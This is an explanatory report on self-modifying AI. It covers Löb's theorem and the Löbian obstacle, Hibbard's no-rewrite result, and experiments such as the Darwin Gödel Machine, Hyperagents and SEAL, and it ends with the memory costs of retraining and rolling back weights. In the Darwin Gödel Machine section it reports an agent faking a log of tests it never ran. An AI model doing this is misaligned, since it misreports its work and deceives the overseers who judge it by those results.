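A system can prove "if this system can prove *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can also prove *P*. If it could prove that conditional for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If the system can prove *S*, then *P*." Assume that the system proves □*P* → *P*. It can then reason in these steps:

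1. Suppose the system can prove *S*. It can then also prove that it can prove *S*, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
2. Combining *S* with the fact that *S* is provable gives *P*, so the system can prove *P*.
3. By the assumption, *P* is true.
4. This shows that if the system can prove *S*, then *P*. But that is exactly what *S* states, so the system has now proved *S*.
5. Since *S* is provable, *P* follows, and the system has proved *P*.

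In the tank example, *P* might be "opening valve 7 at noon is safe". The old controller can prove this itself and accept the new controller's decision about valve 7. But to check every decision this way, it would have to do all of the new controller's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of switching to a faster controller. A version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited memory and time, so the problem isn't confined to idealized machines.

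*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle. The paper studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, which it compares to a repeating pattern of tiles. A system can prove that a sufficiently weaker system proves no false statements, so the old controller could approve a successor with weaker axioms. This is an awkward basis for self-improvement, because that successor could approve a still weaker one, and so on until the axioms were too weak to be useful.

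Löb's theorem is compatible with Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, because it limits which proofs a machine can find, while the optimality theorem describes what follows once the machine has one. Some rewrites seem to avoid the problem. If the old controller can show that the new one will make exactly the same decisions, only sooner, it doesn't have to show separately that each decision is safe. The problem matters when the new controller will face choices that the old one cannot work through.

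One way around this problem is to keep the old controller as a checker. The new controller finds the proofs, and the old one verifies each proof before a valve opens. Verifying a proof is usually much quicker than finding it, so the system keeps most of the gain in speed. But the checker is never replaced, so that part of the system can't be improved.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff look for a way to approve the successor outright. One of their constructions adds an unspecified whole number to the axioms, which roughly limits how many further generations an agent may trust. Each generation uses the same written axioms but reads the number as one lower, so no agent has to trust a system as strong as its own. They present such devices as only a partial solution. These show that a line of successors is logically possible, but leave open what general rule an agent should use when it is uncertain about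 the world and may also rewrite itself.

Another approach is to stop requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can accept that its successor will occasionally be wrong, as long as it expects the successor to do better on average. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. These results concern idealized agents and don't provide a way to estimate whether a particular change to a large program or a set of weights will help.

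### Why a perfect reasoner would not rewrite itself

All these difficulties arise because a program can gain from changing its code. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2012) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that can already work out the best action in every situation has no reason to modify itself.

In Hibbard's model, a policy is a rule that takes the history so far, *h*, and returns two things: the next action, *a*, and the policy to use afterwards, π′. An agent that doesn't modify itself always returns its current policy. The value of a policy π is

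$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha)$$

where *u*(*h*) is the utility of the history so far, and *ha* is that history with the new action added. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. To value the future, the agent averages over the observations it might make next. The best policy, π\*, chooses the action and the next policy that together have the highest value.

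Hibbard's proposition is that π\* always chooses itself as the next policy. If switching to a different policy were strictly better after some history, that policy would have to do better than π\* after at least one possible next observation. But π\* would again choose the best available action and policy at that point, so no other policy could do better.

The result follows almost directly from the definition, since a rewrite can't improve an agent that always makes the best choice. Hibbard assumes that the discount stays constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, as in Schmidhuber's inequality. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) restates the proposition and adds that the agent must have "adequate resources" to calculate all these values.

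Real programs have such resources only for very small tasks. In Hibbard's model, a rewrite can help because the agent's resources are limited, so it can't work out the best action in time with the code it has. The two versions of the staircase program, for example, differ only in speed and memory use, so an agent with unlimited resources would have no reason to prefer either. Limited resources can also cause the agent to misjudge a rewrite and make itself worse.

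An agent with unlimited computing power still has things to learn. In the model, it improves its predictions as it gathers observations, but Hibbard treats this as part of the agent's normal operation and not as a rewrite.

Hibbard also notes that an agent might change its physical implementation to gain computing power or better sensors, and expects agents that account for their own limits to try to increase their resources. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a 100-year life that proves it should spend ten years building faster hardware.

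Hibbard's experiments with a coin game show how much a program's resources can matter. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each program used a table of past play to predict its opponent, and its table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually had all the table space and the other could never recover. More memory would help the losing program, but so would rewriting itself to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, which needs far fewer resources. It would then win half its games on average, however large its opponent's table.

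## What have AI systems gained by rewriting their own code or weights?

AI systems have more than doubled their scores on some programming tests by rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged language model. The researchers who built these systems gave up on proving that a change would help. Instead, the systems run each changed version on test tasks and use the scores to decide what to build on. Only a few experiments have tested whether later versions also get better at making changes, which is harder to establish.

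### The first attempts

Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s that could edit its own methods. It stored its problem-solving rules as code, so it could change them and try out the results. But its success depended heavily on its user, who had to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules.

Early systems also had trouble finding edits worth trying, because most random changes to a program break it. A language model can propose changes that at least resemble what a programmer would write. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues used one in the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. They wrote a short improver program that takes another program, prompts a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well the programs it produced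 performed their tasks. The model's weights stayed the same, so any gain had to come from better ways of prompting the model and choosing among its outputs.

Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, used a single program both to solve problems and to improve itself. It edited its own code while running, much as the staircase program could replace a function in memory.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in this earlier work. The tasks don't always exercise the skills that self-improvement needs, so a system that scores higher may not be better at editing itself. The systems also lack a way to explore changes that don't improve results immediately, so they can get stuck. The paper's own system addresses the first weakness by using programming tasks, because editing a scaffold is itself programming, and the second by keeping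 an archive of earlier versions.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which has a deliberately simple scaffold. It consists of a prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
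2. **Propose a change.** The parent examines the logs of its own test tasks and suggests one new feature.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives this suggestion as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Discard broken offspring.** If the new code doesn't compile, or the new agent can no longer edit a project, the system throws it away.
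5. **Test the rest.** Each agent attempts ten tasks. Those that do well enough attempt 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest go on to a total of 200.
6. **Store the new agent.** It enters the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

Suppose the system chose parents by dividing each agent's score by one plus its number of offspring. An agent with a score of 50% and four offspring would have an adjusted score of 10, while an agent with a score of 30% and no offspring would have 30. The weaker agent would be three times as likely to become the next parent. The actual formula differs, but it also spreads the search over many lines of descent, and no agent's chance falls to zero.

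This lets a bad change lead to a good one. In the run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's account of research it took part in, describes some of these weaker ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs.

### What the scores mean

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of mostly single-file programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

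The agents made the kind of changes an engineer might make. They learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text, instead of handling whole files. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best one. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose scores the benchmark's maintainers had confirmed, but worse than the best proprietary ones.

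The 50% score is weak evidence of how well the agent would program elsewhere. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which people had removed unsolvable tasks, and OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. Zhang, Hu and colleagues thought language models had probably seen SWE-bench tasks during training. The gain over the first agent is more informative, because the first and last agents used the same model, so any tasks it had memorized could help both.

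The best score also includes some luck, because the system picks its winner from dozens of agents using noisy results, which favours agents that happened to do well on those particular tasks. The winner scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both. The SWE-bench result may be too high for the same reason, since it comes from tasks the search also used.

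Some of the gains carried over to other settings. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. When the researchers replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the original scaffold with that model solved 19.0%. The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8% on Polyglot, compared with 35.6% for the original scaffold, a difference of about three tasks out of 225.

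### Did the agents become better editors?

A system like this could improve even if the agents never got better at editing, because it tries many changes and builds on the successful ones. To separate the effect of this search from that of better editing, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every edit. They also ran a version without an archive, which always edited the latest working agent, and one that always edited the agent with the highest score.

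| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, search tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

When only the original agent made edits, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points. Letting each agent edit itself added another 11. On Polyglot, the corresponding gains were 14 and 10 points. More than half of the improvement came from trying many edits and recording the results, which doesn't require recursion. The remaining gain is evidence that later agents became better at editing. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole 10-point gain.

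The full system also produced a larger share of usable agents. In that system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote every edit. The share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents edited themselves. Self-editing seems to help only if the system can go back to a good editor after producing a bad one.

The researchers assume that an agent that scores better on programming tasks will also be better at editing its own code. Their Polyglot results give some reason to doubt this. The agents in that run used OpenAI's o3-mini for the test tasks but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 32.0% on Polyglot and the final one scored 33.3%, so the programming score hardly changed for the model that did the editing. The new tools may still have helped with self-editing,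 since a scaffold is a larger project than a Polyglot exercise, but the test score doesn't show this.

The agents couldn't change the weights of their models, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the tests. The procedure that turned test logs into suggestions was also fixed, and its designers had written it specifically for programming. The agents could still cheat on the tests, and Sakana AI caught one version faking a log of tests it had never run.

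### Making the improvement procedure editable

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that the Darwin Gödel Machine might not work outside programming because getting better at another task, such as writing poetry, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. Their system, which they call a hyperagent, combines two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent itself.

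The starting hyperagent was very simple. Its task agent called a language model once and returned the output. Its meta agent received the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds remaining and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive and the choice of parents worked much as before.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, although nobody had designed the procedure for programming. The researchers then had the system work on two other tasks in a single run, predicting whether a conference had accepted an AI research paper after reading it, and writing the reward rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new rule that would get the robot's body as high as possible.

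These are the median test scores from five runs of each version, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result for paper review:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
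| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The full hyperagent system did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't statistically significant, so its benefit is mainly that it avoids the work of adapting the system by hand. On the robot task, the hyperagents' reward rules almost always made the robot jump, while those from the hand-adapted system often made it stand as tall as it could.

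The paper-review scores overstate how much the system learned about reviewing. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Judging by one of the system's stored notes, about half of its training papers had been accepted, so an agent could score around 0.5 by fixing the format and accepting every paper. Only the improvement from there to 0.71 required some judgement.

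### A test of the ability to improve

*Hyperagents* also tests directly whether a meta agent has become better at its job. The researchers take a meta agent, prevent it from changing any further, and let it produce up to *k* new task agents for a task it hasn't worked on before. They choose the best of these using a separate set of validation tasks. The measure is the gain in test score over the task agent it started with:

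$$\text{imp@}k=\text{score}(A_{\text{best}})-\text{score}(A_{\text{start}})$$

The new task was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, with *k* set to 50. The original meta agent's median gain was zero. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained nothing, which suggests that what they had learned about improvement applied only to their old tasks. Hyperagents that had previously worked on paper review and robot rewards gained 0.630.

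A hyperagent brings both of its parts to the new task, so the researchers also moved each part separately.

| What came from the earlier run | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is better evidence than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments that a system became better at making improvements, because the meta agent stays the same during the test and its old task skills are of little use.

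The researchers attribute the gain to general working methods that the meta agents had written into their own code. One had added a program that records every version's score and calculates whether recent scores are rising. Another addition was a memory for conclusions and plans. According to one entry, version 55 predicted 63% of paper decisions correctly but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was more balanced and got 61% right. The entry included a plan to combine the two. A later entry recorded that the next attempt had accepted 94% of papers and got only 52% right, and the system then tightened its criteria.

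The size of the gain should be treated with caution. The starting task agents again scored zero because of their output format, so a meta agent that checks results and fixes obvious failures would improve the score quickly and by a lot. A fresh hyperagent could also learn to do this. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, fresh hyperagents reached 0.610 and experienced ones 0.640. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so experience gave hyperagents an early advantage but didn't reliably improve the final result.

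The system did slightly better when it started with an existing human-designed grader. It raised the grader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, although the average size of the errors hardly changed.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the model, the tasks, the tests and the method for choosing parents stayed fixed.

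Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) borrowed the design in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* to develop optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a numerical problem. A "hyper agent" edits its own instructions and those of a second agent, which rewrites the algorithm. They report that the algorithms outperformed human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. These scores measure the algorithms, so they don't show whether the hyper agent got better at making improvements.

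### Learning from comparisons between agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its closest successors, an agent usually bases an edit on one failed task. A single failure can be misleading because it may come from a recurring flaw in the agent or from an unusual task. The archive of earlier agents contains a lot of evidence that could help distinguish the two, but these systems used it mainly to choose which agents to modify next.

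*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the archive to inform the edits as well. It keeps the usual edit based on one failure and adds two others. In the first, the agent compares its own logs from different tasks. If it skipped the tests in two failed tasks, that habit is a likely cause. In the second, the agent compares its log with that of an agent from another lineage that attempted the same task. If the other agent succeeded after searching the project for every use of a function, the first can add that step to its own scaffold without copying the other's code.

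The paper explains the expected benefit with a simple model. A scaffold has many parts, each either correct or faulty, and a task succeeds only if all the parts it needs are correct. The chance that an edit fixes a fault is

$$p=s\times\frac{\text{faulty parts among the suspects}}{\text{all suspects}}$$

where *s* is the chance of a successful repair once the editor has picked a faulty part. Suppose a failed task needs eight parts, one of which is faulty. The editor has a one in eight chance of picking the right one. If a second task failed because of the same fault and shares only two parts with the first, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help in this model, but the proof assumes that the comparisons are sound. Two failures with different causes could point the editor to the wrong part.

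The experiment compared the system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which chooses which version to edit next by how well that version's descendants have done, and bases each edit on one failure. Both systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, and each could run up to 200 task evaluations and make up to 24 edits.

On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 41 (68.3%), HGM solved 44 (73.3%) and the Mendel Gödel Machine solved 47 (78.3%). The starting agent's score was well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score of 50%. This comparison is rough because the task sets differed, but it suggests that a newer model can raise scores more than 80 rounds of scaffold editing did.

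The difference was much larger on Polyglot, where HGM raised the starting score of 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2%. A check on the full benchmark gave similar results. The Mendel Gödel Machine's improved scaffold also raised scores on tests not used in the search. On a selection from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for HGM.

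Liu and colleagues also removed one kind of comparison at a time. Without comparisons between tasks, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 79.7%. Without comparisons between lines of descent, it fell to 74.6%, which is lower than the 77.9% scored by HGM, even though HGM makes neither comparison. Perhaps the two kinds of comparison work much better together, but the gap between 74.6% and 77.9% is about two tasks and could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs, so it is hard to judge how close a repeat would come to 93.2%.

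These experiments show that agents got better at programming and that better evidence probably leads to better edits. They don't test whether later agents were better editors. The designers' rules for selecting evidence stayed the same while the archive grew, so a later agent could make a better edit than an early one just because there was more evidence to select from.

### Rewriting the weights

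None of these systems changes the model's weights. Weights are harder to edit directly than code, because a single weight has no readable meaning and one fact or habit may depend on millions of them. Most methods for changing weights therefore have the model influence its own training.

In some of these methods, the model grades its own work. For example, it may answer a maths problem many times and be rewarded for giving the most common answer. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Adapting Language Models* that the model's ability to judge answers limits how far this can go. Their system, SEAL, learns from outside material, and the model writes the training data itself.

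Suppose the material is a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 after eight years of construction. SEAL works in two loops. In the inner loop, the model writes a list of statements that follow from the passage, such as "Work on the bridge began around 1924." This list is called a self-edit. A conventional training program then adjusts the weights to fit the statements:

$$\theta'=\text{SFT}(\theta,\text{SE})$$

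Here θ stands for the current weights, SE for the self-edit and SFT for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example texts. The changed model answers questions about the bridge without seeing the passage.

In the outer loop, the system compares several self-edits and finds the one that led to the best answers. It then discards the inner changes, returns to θ, and trains the model to write self-edits more like that one. Only the model's skill at writing self-edits carries over from round to round. A self-edit that helped an older version may not help the current one, so the system generates and scores new ones in every round.

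The researchers tested SEAL on SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. Accuracy without the passage rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Training data the model wrote for itself also worked better than data written by OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1. A plausible reason is that the outer loop had trained the model to write data that helps it learn, while GPT-4.1 had no such training.

The second test used a small model with one billion weights and visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Here, a self-edit specifies how to prepare the examples for training (by rotating or reflecting them, for instance) and which training settings to use. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it. Without any change to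 its weights, the model solved none of the puzzles.

That comparison measures the ability to improve fairly directly, because the task is to produce an update that works. But the experiment was very small. The final test had eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so the two percentages stand for 29 and 8 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that this model could solve with the right training settings. Even after the outer loop, SEAL did worse than the best settings people had worked out by hand.

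Two standard reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding its successful outputs, proved unstable, so the researchers switched to a simpler one that trains only on the successful self-edits. The SQuAD questions cover only the new passages, so the model could score well even if it had forgotten something else.

SEAL keeps more of the improvement procedure fixed than hyperagents do. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or changes the scaffold. In SEAL, it can only supply training data and settings, and the training method stays the same. The paper's own study, on a model with eight billion weights, has a similar restriction.

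A network can also change weights without running a training program each time. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to work by Schmidhuber in the early 1990s, in which one network writes the weights of another. It produces two lists of numbers, *k* and *v*, and adds their product to the second network's table of weights, *W*:

$$W\leftarrow W+vk^{\top}$$

If *k* has length 1, the second network's response to the input *k* changes by exactly *v*, so the first network can store an association in a single step. In a 1993 version, Schmidhuber combined the two networks into one that received its own errors or rewards as input and modified its own weights. Researchers have since built modern versions. In the original two-network system, the first network still had to learn through gradient descent, the usual training method, how to change the second network's weights.

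## How much memory does self-modification take?

Editing a scaffold takes almost no extra memory. Retraining all the weights of a large language model takes about eight times as much memory as running it, although engineers can reduce this a lot by changing fewer weights or storing numbers less precisely.

### What the system has to store

A system that modifies itself may need room for:

- the running version
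- the candidate, meaning the changed version it might switch to
- a rollback copy of the last version that worked
- working space for making the change
- an archive, if new versions can start from old ones

One copy can serve two purposes. After a switch, for example, the version that was running becomes the rollback copy. A model needs fast memory close to the processor only while it runs or trains, so rollback copies and archives can stay on disk, which is much cheaper and slower.

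Scaffolds are small. In Zhang and colleagues' public code for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the original agent's main program is a single file, and the language models run on other companies' computers. A scaffold of 10,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, takes up 0.4 megabytes, so an archive of 80 versions takes up 32 megabytes. The logs from testing those versions could easily take up more.

Weights are much larger. A model with 70 billion weights, at the usual 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). The running version and a complete candidate need 280 GB together, and an archive of 80 complete copies needs 11,200 GB. If the system stores every version in full, changing a single weight uses another 140 GB.

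### Overwriting the old version or keeping two

Writing the new version over the old one saves the most space, but an interruption can leave a broken system. If the power fails halfway through, a program's file may contain the beginning of the new code and the end of the old. The program may then be unable to start or repair itself. A half-updated set of weights can be harder to notice, because the model may still load and produce text, but of lower quality.

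Many Android phones avoid this by keeping two copies of the operating system, in slots A and B. The phone runs from one slot while the update goes into the other, and then switches. If an error occurs during or just after the update, the phone can return to the old slot, according to the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*. Keeping two copies roughly doubles the storage for the system. A later design, Virtual A/B, stores only the changed blocks during an update, according to the online guide AOSP Books. The Android Open Source Project's *Implement Virtual A/B* says this design reserves half as much space for the system as the earlier one.

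A company can update a language model in the same way, by loading the new weights beside the old ones and then redirecting requests. This keeps the service running, but for the 70-billion-weight model it takes 280 GB of fast memory. If the company can tolerate a pause, it can stop the model and replace the old weights with the new ones, which takes only 140 GB. It can still roll back if it keeps a copy of the old weights on disk.

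### Why training takes 16 bytes per weight

These figures cover storing and running the model. Training needs several more numbers for each weight. One is the gradient, *g*, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the model's error. Adam, the most widely used method for turning gradients into updates, also keeps two running averages. The momentum, *m*, averages recent gradients, and the variance, *v*, averages their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, each step computes

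$$m\leftarrow\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here *w* is the weight and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1 and control how slowly older gradients fade from the averages. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by about η per step, while one whose gradients keep changing sign moves less. Both averages have to stay in memory between steps.

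*ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual accounting:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---:|
| Weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Momentum, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Variance, in 32 bits | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** |

At 16 bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take 1,120 GB. *BAdam* (2024) counts the gradients in 32 bits instead, which raises the total to 18 bytes per weight, or 1,260 GB.

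Training needs the more precise master copy because the updates are tiny. In the common 16-bit format, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so an increase of less than about 0.002 rounds back to 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.5 stored only in this format would never change. The small increases add up in the master copy until, after about 650 steps in the same direction, the 16-bit weight changes.

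The 16 bytes per weight don't include activations, the intermediate results that training keeps to calculate the gradients. Their size depends on both the size of the model and how much text it processes at once. In *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), standard training of a model with 8 billion weights used about 188 GB of memory at its peak, compared with 128 GB at 16 bytes per weight. Activations probably account for most of the difference.

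A rollback copy for training is also larger than one for running the model. To resume exactly where it stopped, the training program needs the master weights and both averages. These take 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for the large model.

### Storing the numbers less precisely

FlashOptim reduces the total from 16 bytes per weight to 7. It replaces the 32-bit master weight with a 16-bit weight and an 8-bit correction, and it stores the momentum and variance in 8 bits each. Simply rounding to 8 bits made training fail in one experiment, so the method first rescales the values to spread them more evenly over the available numbers. Training the 70-billion-weight model would then take 490 GB, and a saved copy for resuming training would take 350 GB instead of 840.

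Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality. After training on mathematics, the 8-billion-weight model solved 75.0% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 75.1% for the standard method. They didn't test a larger model, and they acknowledge that other tasks may be more sensitive to rounding. *FP8-LM* (2023) had already reduced memory use to 6 bytes per weight by using 8-bit numbers, but that is still three times what the model needs to run.

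### Changing the weights through a small adapter

A bigger saving comes from leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The standard method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights form large tables, or matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains a narrow matrix *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and a flat matrix *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The changed matrix is

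$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so it can change every entry, but it contains only *r*(*d* + *k*) independent numbers to store. The number *r* is the rank. If *d* and *k* are both 8,192 and *r* is 16, the adapter has 262,144 numbers, compared with 67.1 million in *W*. That is 0.4%. Restricting the changes to rank one makes them smaller still, and the household agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) made such an edit to one matrix in a few lines of code.

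If the same proportion held for the whole 70-billion-weight model, the adapter would have about 280 million weights. Training them at 16 bytes each would take about 4.5 GB. The frozen model takes another 140 GB, so the total would fall from 1,120 GB to about 145 GB, again not counting activations. QLoRA, a method from 2023, also compresses the frozen weights to about 4 bits each, which would cut the total to roughly 40 GB.

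Adapters also reduce the memory needed for rollback, because the original weights don't change and the system can return to them by removing the adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes that a server can keep many adapters in memory and run them side by side on one copy of the model, so the running version and a candidate could share the same 140 GB. At 2 bytes per number, an adapter takes up about 0.6 GB. An archive of 80 adapters takes 45 GB, compared with 11,200 GB for 80 full copies of the model.

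This advantage shrinks if the system merges each adapter into the weights before training the next. Rounding means that subtracting a merged adapter only approximately restores the old weights, so an exact rollback again requires a stored copy.

### What adapters lose in quality

How well an adapter learns depends on its size and the amount of new information. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that adapters matched full training on small and medium-sized sets of examples but learned less efficiently when the data exceeded their capacity. Adapters also did worse when they were applied only to the model's attention matrices.

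In reinforcement learning, even a rank-one adapter was enough. The company's explanation is that the model had little to learn. The experiment used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each. If each attempt provides one bit of information (right or wrong), the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn, and the rank-one adapter had 3 million weights. By this argument, a coding assistant that learns only from whether its tests pass should manage with a small adapter, while one that has to absorb a new library's entire documentation would need a larger one.

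Results from 2026 suggest that the rank still has to be chosen carefully. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-weight model on newer text and tested it with questions about events. Small adapters did slightly worse than full training, and larger ones matched or slightly exceeded it. But in *Structure Over Scale* (2026), reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-weight model worked about equally well across low ranks, then collapsed between rank 64 and rank 128. Thinking Machines saw no collapse with a closely related model, but it picked the best learning rate for each rank. *Structure Over Scale* used a common procedure and a single random seed, so poorly chosen settings may have caused the collapse.

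Repeated updates are harder for adapters than a single one. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) reports that adapters often do worse than full training when a model learns from mixed material or from one task after another. Part of the reason may be that high-rank adapters concentrate their changes in far fewer directions than their rank allows. Penalizing this concentration reduced forgetting in the paper's experiments. A self-improving system has to keep what it learned in earlier rounds, so these findings matter more for it than the good results from single rounds of training.

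*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, so an adapter that matches full training on the target task could still behave differently on other tasks.

### Storing only the differences

Even when training updates every master weight, the version that runs may hardly change. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights do not change from one step of reinforcement learning to the next, because the rounding that makes a master copy necessary also removes most small updates. The training program can send the running model a patch that lists only the changed weights and their new values. For a model with 7 billion weights, the patch takes 140 MB instead of 14 GB,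 and the patched model is bit-for-bit identical to a full copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports similar savings, by a factor of 60 to 101, for models with up to 671 billion weights.

Such a patch contains only the new values, so it can't restore the old ones. If the system first saves the values it is about to overwrite, it has a second patch, about the same size, that reverses the update. It can then update in place and still return to the old version without storing a second full copy. However, going back 50 versions requires 50 patches, and one damaged patch can make all the older versions unrecoverable. Saving a full copy occasionally limits how many versions can be lost this way.

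Making a patch can also take more memory than storing it. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) points out that several of these methods keep a complete copy of the previous weights to find what changed. Its method reconstructs the overwritten values instead.

Storing only the differences between versions saves less space when the versions differ more. *TensorDex* (2026) compressed five variants of a 3-billion-weight model by storing their differences from other versions. Using the original model as the reference for all five saved 29% of the space, and choosing the best reference for each saved 47%. Public collections of models often lack reliable records of which model came from which, but a self-improving system can record the parent of every version in its archive.

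Approximate differences can be much smaller. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) describes a method that stores the changes to an 8-billion-weight model in 2.97 GB, about a fifth of the full size, and applies them in 0.80 seconds, compared with 2.08 seconds to load the full model. The average score on five common benchmarks didn't fall, but these tests could easily fail to detect a change in a rarer skill, so an exact difference is safer for a rollback copy.

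### Stored text that no longer matches the model

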